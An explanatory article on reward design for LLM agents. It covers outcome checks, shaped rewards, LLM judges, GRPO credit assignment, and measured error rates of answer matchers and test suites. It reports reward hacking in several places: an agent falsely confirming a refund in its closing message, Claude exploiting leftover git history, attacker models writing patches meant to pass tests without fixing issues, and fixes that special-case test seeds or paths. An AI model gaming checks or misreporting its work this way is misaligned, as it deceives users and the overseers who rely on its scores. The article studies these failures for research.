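# Reward designs for LLM agents: outcome rewards, shaped rewards and LLM judges, and how reliable they are

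## What is a reward for an LLM agent, and how can it be computed?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by acting repeatedly in an environment. It might query a database, edit a file or write to a customer, and it can use each reply to choose its next action. Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error and requires a reward, a number that expresses how well each attempt went. They also use such numbers to compare finished agents. Where a task has one known answer, a program can compute the number by comparing two strings, the agent's answer and the known one. A support conversation with several database calls is harder to score, and the available methods differ in what they reward and in the errors they produce.

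### The parts of the learning problem

A turn is one action by the agent and the environment's reply. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's messages, its tool calls and all the replies. The policy is the language model itself, seen as a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. For agents that operate websites, *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) defines the state as the text in the prompt, the action as the text the model generates in response, and the reward as 1 for success and −1 for failure. The scale is a convention, and many systems use 1 and 0.

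Software around the model executes its tool calls and returns the results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this software the harness and distinguishes it from the policy, because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights but not the harness.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training a chatbot on single answers as a case where the episode ends after one response. An agent acts many times, its actions can change the environment, and it sees only part of the environment's state. For example, a support agent knows only what its queries have returned about an order. The program that computes the reward usually has more information, because it can inspect the whole database and the correct solution.

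The learning rule itself is fairly simple. The policy attempts a task several times, and because the model samples its words with some randomness, the attempts differ. Each attempt receives a reward. Training subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward to expect on that task, and the difference is the advantage. A small change to the weights then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the actions in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this family, the change is the average over attempts of

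(R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward, b the baseline, and π(a | s) the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability. Suppose that four of ten attempts earn 1 and six earn 0, and that the baseline is their average, 0.4 (GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes its baseline from a group average in this way). The successful attempts then have an advantage of +0.6 and the failures −0.4. No separate decision-making network is necessary: training adjusts the language model until, in the words of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it "assigns higher probability to token sequences that earn higher reward" (tokens are the word pieces that a model reads and writes).

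The formula has no term for why an attempt succeeded, so any behavior that appears more often in rewarded attempts than in unrewarded ones becomes more probable, whether or not it helped.

### One refund, scored three ways

A customer wants her money back for a $40 kettle that she bought with a credit card. This fictional case follows the pattern that *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses to test customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer, the agent works through database tools, and the shop's rules limit what the agent may do. In this case, the agent needs five turns.

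1. It looks up the customer by her email address, and the database returns her customer number.
2. It opens the order, which shows a delivered kettle, $40, paid by credit card.
3. It opens the refund rules, which allow refunds on delivered goods and require that the money go back to the original means of payment.
4. It calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the card.
5. It tells the customer that $40 will arrive on her card.

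An outcome reward is given once, at the end, and depends only on the final result. The program that computes it is called an outcome check. In the kettle example, the check compares the database after the conversation with a copy that already contains the correct refund. The two match, so the reward is 1. τ-bench also checks whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as a price, as literal text. It scores the database and the messages 0 or 1 each, then multiplies the two scores. Such a check is fast and involves no opinion, but writing the tasks takes more work because each must allow exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and reviewed the tasks with low success rates for ambiguous instructions.

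A shaped reward is an outcome reward with added reward for intermediate steps. For example, an agent could receive 0.25 at each of four checkpoints: customer identified, order found, rules opened and correct refund issued. The first three reward intermediate steps, and the fourth rewards the outcome. The run above reaches all four, so its total reward is 1.00. The designer chooses the amounts. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a scheme for airline-service agents that gives 0.3 for a tool call that only reads data, alongside the outcome reward. Step scores can also come from a process reward model, which is trained to score single steps of a trajectory.

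The third kind of grader is an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's answer or trajectory. A judge can work from a general instruction, which leaves its criteria implicit, or from a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria that it checks one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats whether the criteria are implicit or explicit as the main difference between the two. A short rubric for the kettle refund could give 0.5 if the refund follows rules that the agent looked up, 0.3 if the agent told the customer the right amount and destination, and 0.2 if the message was clear and courteous. The run meets all three criteria, so it earns 1.0.

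In another version of this run, only turn 3 differs. The agent opens the kettle's product page instead of the refund rules, guesses that the money should go back to the card, and happens to be right. The database check still returns 1, the checkpoints give 0.75, and the judge gives 0.5 because it awards no points for the largest item in its rubric.

Which number is right depends on what the shop wants. The customer has her money, but the agent guessed, and the same guess would cost the shop money on an order where the rules forbid a refund. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 from their own check may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation, since an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the rules require. However, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, advises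 that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. The guide also recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that verifies the customer and then fails to process the refund is still better than one that fails immediately.

The pattern is different if the agent reads the rules but sends the $40 to a store gift card in turn 4, and still promises in its closing message that the money will go to the credit card.

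| Run | Final database | Four checkpoints | Judge with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five turns correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Turn 3 changed: rules never opened, refund correct | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Turn 4 changed: refund sent to a gift card | 0 | 0.75 | 0.2 if the judge checks the tool call, 1.0 if it relies on the closing message |

Both faulty runs score 0.75 on the checkpoints, although only one of the two customers received her refund as the rules require. The judge's score for the gift-card run depends on how carefully the judge reads.

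Real systems mix these methods. Anthropic's guide also has a refund example, which combines a check that the refund is in the database, a list of required tool calls, a ten-turn limit, and a rubric whose criteria include whether the agent showed empathy. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum of criteria at the end of the trajectory, with task completion as the main one. The judge also receives privileged information about the correct way to solve the problem, which should make the gift-card error easier to catch.

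### Training on a score and testing with it

The same check can be used to train an agent or to test it, depending on whether the policy adapts to the score. The airline-service work above used the original τ-bench for training and τ²-bench, a separate, updated set of tasks, for evaluation.

In evaluation, a judge that relies on closing messages overstates the agent's success rate but does not change the agent's behavior. In training, the gift-card run with its confident message earns 1.0, its actions become more probable, and the next batch of attempts contains more like it. The judge's error rate therefore rises during training even though the judge has not changed. A policy could end up confidently confirming every refund, whatever the refund tool returned. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task better. The choice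 of judge can matter even when the rubric stays the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found meaningful differences between policies trained with different judges on a fixed rubric.

The separation between training and testing is not perfect. Developers choose prompts, harnesses and model versions by their evaluation scores, so the system slowly adapts to the evaluations. An agent can also exploit a test it never trained on. Anthropic reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by examining the git history (the record of past code changes) left over from earlier trials. Chen and colleagues warn of correlated bias, where the signals used to train an agent and those used to test it are based on shared assumptions about what counts as progress. Such a test would tend to miss the faults that the training had rewarded.

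### Counting a grader's mistakes

A false positive is a wrong result that the grader rewards, and a false negative is a correct result that it rejects. The gift-card run with a score of 1.0 is a false positive. In an example from Anthropic that is close to a false negative, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's rules on a τ²-bench booking task and "failed" the test as written, although its solution was better for the user. Faulty tasks can also produce false negatives. According to *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version of τ-bench, the benchmark contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single fixed answer, even after revisions.

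The run without the refund rules is a false positive only if a correct result includes following the procedure. Someone has to decide whether it does before counting false positives. Suppose people then label 100 refund trajectories, and a judge grades them (the counts are illustrative).

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result | 76 | 4 (false negatives) | 80 |
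| Wrong result | 10 (false positives) | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The judge matches the labels in 86 of 100 cases, but a judge that accepted everything would match them in 80, because 80 of the cases are good. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of good cases accepted and the share of bad cases rejected. This judge scores (76/80 + 10/20)/2 = (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 0.725, while one that accepts everything scores 0.5.

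*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer this measure for comparing agents. If a judge accepts a share TPR of right results and a share FPR of wrong ones, a true difference Δx between two agents' success rates appears as (TPR − FPR) · Δx. For the judge in the table, the factor TPR − FPR is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Two agents that succeed on 60% and 80% of tasks would appear to succeed on 77% and 86%, so both look better than they are and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 9. This factor, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order.

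Choosing a judge by plain accuracy can lead to the wrong choice. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has the higher balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the two rates (0.81 against 0.75). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of them, against 67.5% for accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than a coin toss, and the margin may not carry over to real judges.

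Cohen's kappa is the other common measure. It takes the agreement between two graders and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement. In the table the labels call 80% of the runs right and the judge accepts 86%. Two graders who guessed at those rates would agree in 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716 of cases, and κ = (0.86 − 0.716)/(1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The example in Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, has two obstetricians who agree on 85% of 20 fetal heart-rate traces, which is almost the same raw agreement, and yet their kappa is 0.69. Their two categories are closer to equal in size, so chance explains less of the agreement. Among the medical uses of LLM judges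 that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews, one dataset shows a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

Collot and colleagues object to kappa partly because it depends on the mix of cases in this way. If 98% of the runs in the example were right and the judge's error rates on right and wrong runs stayed the same, kappa would fall to about 0.23 while balanced accuracy remained at 0.725. They also object that kappa measures consistency between two graders, whereas a judge should be chosen for its accuracy against the truth. That objection holds when the labels are reliable. But kappa is reasonable to report, preferably with the counts beside it, when the labels come from a person who also makes mistakes, because the comparison is then between two fallible graders.

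### From human preferences to agents

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) divides the history of rewards for language models into three phases. In 2022 and 2023, developers trained a reward model on human preferences between answers, then trained the language model to score well on it. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method on single responses of around 500 tokens. From 2023 to 2025, developers shifted their focus to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on mathematical problems with correct-or-incorrect rewards, and single responses to hard competition problems grew to 30,000 tokens or more. The third phase, from 2024 on, applies reinforcement learning to agents, whose trajectories run from 10 to over 100 turns. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, agents averaged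 about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Most agents still receive a reward only at the end of the trajectory. Meanwhile, rewards based on a model's judgment have returned for tasks without a checkable answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric rewards as the way to extend training to such tasks, though one that depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

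## How does a single reward at the end train a task of many steps?

When an agent's only reward comes after the last of fifty turns, training has to use that one number to adjust the probability of every action the agent took. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. This is about the simplest approach, and it causes many of the difficulties with long tasks.

### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is widely used for language models, that needs less compute. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the remaining reward from any point in an attempt. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token of an output receives a score. GRPO removes the value model and compares attempts at the same task with one another. One round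 of training goes as follows.

1. The policy makes G attempts at the same task.
2. The outcome check gives each attempt a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. Training subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantage of attempt i:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

4. Every token that the model wrote in attempt i receives the advantage Aᵢ.
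5. The weights change as in REINFORCE, with Aᵢ in place of R − b.

Suppose the agent attempts the kettle refund eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. This standard deviation divides by G, as in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026); dividing by G − 1 would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. Either way, the eight advantages add up to zero.

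Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven succeed, each has an advantage of +0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as one of GRPO's biases, since a smaller standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The original formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a token in a long failed attempt receives a weaker penalty than a token in a short one. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits both divisions.

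GRPO keeps step 5 from changing the policy too much at once in two ways. It penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, and it stops reinforcing a token once the token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. With a limit of 0.2 on this change, for example, a token in a successful attempt is no longer reinforced once its probability has grown by 20%. The limit is chosen partly by trial. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a limit of 10 in one training stage because a low limit can cut off the learning signal for many tokens. However, a high limit can make training unstable.

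### Long tasks produce few successes

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability 0.95 and one failed step ruins the attempt, a 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time and a 50-step task 8%. To reach 36% on the 50-step task, the agent would need a success rate of about 98% per step. Real agents can notice a failed call and repeat it, so their success rate may fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

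Under GRPO, a low success rate also means that many groups of attempts provide no learning signal. When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group has no effect on the policy beyond the pull toward the reference copy. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02, all eight fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%.

| Steps in the task | Attempts that succeed | Groups of eight without signal |
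|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 13% |
| 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 50 | 8% | 53% |
| 76 | 2% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

In almost all of the 13% of groups in the top row, every attempt succeeded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatically computed rewards, notes that groups without signal are common even when the check makes no mistakes.

Even the groups that do have a signal get little information per token. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and about 0.14 bits on average when only 2% of attempts pass, while an attempt at a software repair can run to 131,000 tokens. In their survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass-or-fail signal becomes less informative as the task gets longer, in both training and evaluation.

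### Penalties for turns that were right

In one of the six failed refund attempts, the agent cancels another of the customer's orders by mistake at turn 3 and has no tool to restore it. It then opens the refund rules, refunds the kettle to the card and writes an accurate message. The database check returns 0 because of the canceled order, so every token of the attempt receives −0.58, including those of the correct refund. In Zhang's account of credit assignment, this is the central weakness of episode-level methods on long tasks, where dozens of correct actions can receive the same penalty as one wrong call.

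Over many attempts, the penalties on steps that didn't cause the failure cancel out. If all eight attempts open with the same customer lookup, its eight advantages add up to zero and its probability doesn't change. The mistaken cancellation appears only in failed attempts, so its advantages are all negative and it becomes less probable. Once the order is gone, every continuation earns 0 and receives the same advantage of −0.58. Making one continuation less probable makes its alternatives more probable, and the policy samples each continuation in proportion to its probability, so these effects also cancel on average. They don't cancel within any single batch, so a correct refund call can lose probability by chance.

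The averaging is slow when a decision has a modest effect. Suppose the agent can look up an order in two ways, and attempts succeed 30% of the time with one and 20% with the other. The 10-point difference exceeds twice its standard error only after about 150 attempts with each, or about 37 groups of eight for a single decision. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* describes the same problem as extra variance in the updates. Training can still work because tasks resemble one another. An agent that handles thousands of refunds makes the same kind of lookup in all of them, so the evidence adds up across tasks. Methods that estimate separate credit for each step are meant to reduce the number of attempts needed.

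### The case for rewarding only the outcome

An outcome reward scores the result the developer wants, so a policy cannot earn it by passing checkpoints without finishing the task. The reward also doesn't depend on the method, so a policy that finds a shorter route the developer didn't foresee still earns all of it. A single check at the end also gives the policy less to exploit than a separate score for every turn.

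An outcome reward can still be unreliable because the check can return a wrong result. It also reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as careful work. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) lists the ability to correct such cases as one advantage of step rewards.

The best-known evidence for training on outcomes is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek started from a base model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples because it suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required tags. The model produced 16 outputs for each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million outputs. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics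 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the outputs grew longer and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although the reward did not directly score either behavior.

R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-R1, the model for general use, was therefore trained in further stages with example conversations, a reward for keeping to one language, and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The evidence for outcome reward thus comes mainly from R1-Zero, though the format reward also contributed to that model's results. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks, both for individual steps and for outcomes, because of reward hacking.

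It is less clear how far this carries over to agents. R1-Zero wrote one long response per question and had no environment to act in. Its base model also started with a success rate of 15.6%. At that rate, only about 7% of groups of 16 responses would contain no success, though an average can hide questions that the model almost never solved. According to a Nature Asia press release on the published paper, performance on some tasks, such as those in software engineering, had not yet improved markedly.

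Outcome rewards are still the usual choice for agents in Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies weighted criteria at the end of the trajectory, which is close to a pure outcome reward. By contrast, the airline agents trained with Iterative Reward Calibration also earn rewards during the task.

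### Do step rewards need less data?

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, there is a limit to how much data a learner saves when every step has its own reward. They consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which show either the reward of every step (step supervision) or only the total (outcome supervision). Their theorem implies that outcome supervision requires more data by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps H, whereas earlier analyses allowed for an exponential factor.

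The proof comes with a procedure. The learner fits a model that assigns a reward to each step, choosing it so that the step rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then uses this model to label the steps of the remaining records, and applies any algorithm that needs step rewards. For every policy, the error in its estimated value is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n),

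where n is the number of trajectories, |𝓡| the number of candidate reward models and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, at any step, between how often the new policy takes an action in a given state and how often the policy behind the records took it.

Covering single steps requires much less than covering whole trajectories. Take a 20-step task with two options per step, where the recorded policy chose at random and the new policy always picks the same option. At each step the new policy picks its option twice as often, so C is 2. But it produces its one trajectory about a million times (2²⁰) as often as the random policy did. The theorem requires only the smaller number. This is surprising, because a fitted reward model could overestimate the reward at turn 2, underestimate it at turn 5 and still match the totals. Jia and colleagues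 rule this out by observing that many recorded trajectories pass through the same state. Different beginnings then combine with different endings, so a large error in either part shows up in the totals.

The theorem rests on assumptions about the data and the reward:

- The records cover the states and actions that the new policy will use.
- A state contains everything that matters for what happens next.
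- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true step reward is among the candidate models.

Long agent tasks generally do not meet all of these conditions. An agent's state is usually its full history, so two attempts that differ at turn 1 never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in token-by-token text generation, state coverage essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories, because the last state contains the trajectory. The same seems to apply to an agent that conditions on its whole history, and C in the example would then rise from 2 to about a million.

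The sum is also a poor description of tasks in which every step has to succeed. Ren and Xie (2026) study this case in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, where the outcome is the product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1. They construct tasks that resemble combination locks, in which each step has a hidden correct choice and the outcome is 1 only if all the choices are right. Nearly every recorded attempt then ends in 0 and gives almost no information about which choice was wrong. Even with good coverage of single steps, a learner may need at least 2^(H−2) trajectories for a task of H steps to come within 1/8 of the best policy's success rate. That is about 262,000 trajectories for 20 steps, and far too many to collect for 50.

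Writing the final reward as a sum of step rewards, with zeros everywhere except at the last step, is always possible but does not avoid the problem. The last state then has to record whether all earlier steps succeeded, and random attempts hardly ever reach the state in which they did. However, the exponential figure is a worst case for data from a poor policy. A language model that already gets 95% of its steps right opens a 20-step lock in 36% of its attempts. In practice, the difficulty therefore depends on how often the policy succeeds before training begins.

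When the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, Ren and Xie give exact growth rates for the number of trajectories needed to learn a task of H steps. The number grows as H⁴ when only the total is seen and as H³ when each step's reward is seen, so outcome supervision needs roughly H times as many trajectories. But step supervision needs H labels per trajectory. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a legal compliance assistant reasons in 12 steps, and an expert or a model must label all 12 for step supervision but give only one verdict for outcome supervision. At these growth rates, the two need about the same total number of labels, so which is cheaper would depend on whether labels or trajectories cost more.

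GRPO learns from new attempts that the policy generates as it improves, rather than from a fixed set of records. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this type of learner. It shows that outcome rewards suffice if some single distribution of data could cover all the policies under consideration, and that the number of attempts needed then grows as H³, where H is the number of steps. Outcome rewards can also make short tasks hard to learn. In a two-step task constructed in the paper, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function under outcome rewards, but only quadratically under step rewards.

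All the positive results concern algorithms that explicitly fit step rewards, which GRPO does not do. They show that outcomes can contain enough information to learn from, but leave open whether copying one advantage onto every token extracts it. Jia and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and attribute any gap in practice more to the algorithms than to the data.

### Getting more from the same reward

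Several remedies leave the reward as it is and change which attempts the policy learns from. The most direct is to make more attempts per task. If each attempt has a 0.02 probability of success, the share of groups without a success falls from 85% with eight attempts to 72% with 16 and 27% with 64. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 149 attempts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question, but each had at most 1,024 tokens. If each attempt at a software repair uses 131,000 tokens, 64 attempts use 8.4 million. A lone success among 64 attempts also receives an advantage of +7.94, which strongly reinforces everything the agent did in that attempt, including actions that did not contribute to the success.

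Another remedy is to drop the groups without signal, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does according to Gupta and Joshi. These groups add nothing to the update but still count in the average. In a batch of 32 tasks with a success probability of 0.02, only about five groups would have a signal. Filling all 32 places with useful groups would take around 215 groups, or 1,700 attempts, so filtering makes the updates steadier but doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed per success.

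Filtering also leaves a bias in place. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that group averages underestimate the advantage of attempts at hard tasks and overestimate it at easy ones. For example, this can happen when the true success rate is 0.02. A group of eight attempts that has any signal must include at least one success, so its average is at least 0.125. A success then appears at most 0.875 above the baseline, instead of the correct 0.98. In long tasks, some attempts also reach the length limit before they finish. According to Gupta and Joshi, scoring these as failures acts like noise in the reward, and leaving them out helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

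A curriculum begins with easier tasks and moves to harder ones as the policy improves. Suppose the agent gets 82% of its steps right. It then completes a 20-step task 2% of the time, and most groups of eight attempts provide no training signal because every attempt fails. On a five-step version of the task it succeeds 37% of the time, and about 97% of groups contain both successes and failures. If training on the short version raises the rate per step to 95%, the agent succeeds in 36% of attempts at the 20-step task, which is often enough to train on that task directly. However, the skill may not carry over from short tasks to long ones, since a five-step task gives no practice in remembering at turn 40 what the customer asked for at turn 2.

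## How often do automatic outcome checks give the wrong verdict?

An outcome check compares an attempt with something prepared in advance, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or a copy of the correct database. Researchers measure the check's errors by grading the same attempts again more carefully, using people, stronger models or additional tests. Answer matchers reject many correct answers and accept few wrong ones. Test suites make both kinds of error. Database comparisons can accept a run in which the agent skipped a step that the rules require.

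### Answer matchers

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. The simplest matchers compare strings. Others parse the mathematical notation, so they can match some equal expressions that are written differently.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used matchers on a reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets and one general-science dataset. GPT-4o's labels served as the ground truth, and human graders who checked 1,000 of them agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93). The table gives each matcher's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that are accepted). Mathematics recall is averaged over the four datasets.

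| Matcher | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Precision, science | Recall, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly string comparison) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

The matchers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. The matchers also rejected a larger share of correct answers as the models that wrote them became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult questions that only strong models can solve and whose answers the matchers handle badly. An error rate measured on the current policy could therefore be too low for a later, stronger one.

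A matcher with high precision can still miss some wrong answers, because precision also depends on how many answers are wrong. If 80% of answers are right, a matcher with a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.99 accepts nearly 4% of the wrong ones. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) found that a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, though it rejected 52 correct ones. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference was the equal fraction 448/15625.

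*TinyV* (2025) looked for correct answers among rejected ones and found that most of the wrong rejections came from differences in language, formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses it examined were correct. This is a share of the rejections, so we can infer little about recall from it alone. For example, a matcher with a recall of 0.90 would produce the same share if about 86% of all the answers were right.

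*Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tests matchers on rewrites of the reference answer that preserve its mathematical meaning, so any rejection must be an error and no second grader is needed. Four matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of one software library disagreed on half of them. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on inputs it was meant to handle. Models may not write such variants often, so these figures are not estimates of the error rate in training, but they suggest that developers could remove many errors by changing the settings.

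The same audit also found a false positive in one matcher, which accepts answers that are off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would produce this error.

The errors are concentrated on certain questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a matcher's failures across eight attempts at the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. If a reference answer has an unusual form, the matcher may reject every correct attempt, and that group of attempts then provides no learning signal.

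### Test suites that accept wrong programs

A test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It accepts any program that is right on those inputs, even if the program is wrong on others.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks of this kind. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The agent sees the issue and the old code and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Some of the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. Others pass both before and after the fix, so they can catch patches that break something else.

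*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks accept a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix. An attacking model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the fix, and proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. For each patch that passed, a script called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared its behavior with that of the developers' fix.

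With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted such a patch. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%, falling to 32.0% when the attacker could not see the fix. The tests were the same throughout, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Gupta and Joshi give an older figure of 28.5% from the first version of Rajan's paper, which counted three tasks where the only passing patches were copies of the real fix.

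These rates may overstate how many patches are wrong, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be valid. The rates for the two attackers are 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes. The sample is also narrow, since the 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

An attack shows what a task allows, but most agents are trying to solve the issue, so Rajan also examined agent-submitted patches that had passed the tests. The first two rows exclude patches identical to the reference fix.

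| Source of the accepted patches | Patches examined | Wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (training data) | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym (training data) | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces (training data) | 384 | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE (leaderboard, top five models) | 1,344 | 0.9% |

One of the wrong fixes in SWE-smith detects the random seeds that the tests use and returns answers from a prepared table. Another has a special case for the exact path that the test checks.

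Language models made all the final judgments in the table, and the result depends on how strict they are. In the SWE-smith data, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue, but the first reviewing model classified only about a third of these as wrong. Counting every patch that either of two reviewing models marked wrong raises the rate from 6.9% to 10.5%. Results differ much more between studies. On DeepSWE, TestJack, an audit that writes new tests for each accepted patch, refuted 43.5% of accepted attempts, while Rajan confirmed 0.9% as wrong. The two used different models and attempts. Rajan's figure is also a lower bound, because its rule requires a demonstrated difference on a stated requirement plus three model verdicts. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

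Extended tests can also give wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

A project's maintainers may reject a patch that does what the issue asks, because they also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked maintainers to review agents' patches in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as a human contributor could, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents could eventually deliver.

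### Test suites that reject correct programs

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the opposite error in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, where the tests reject correct solutions. Some tests require a detail that isn't in the issue, and others accept only one of several possible readings of the issue.

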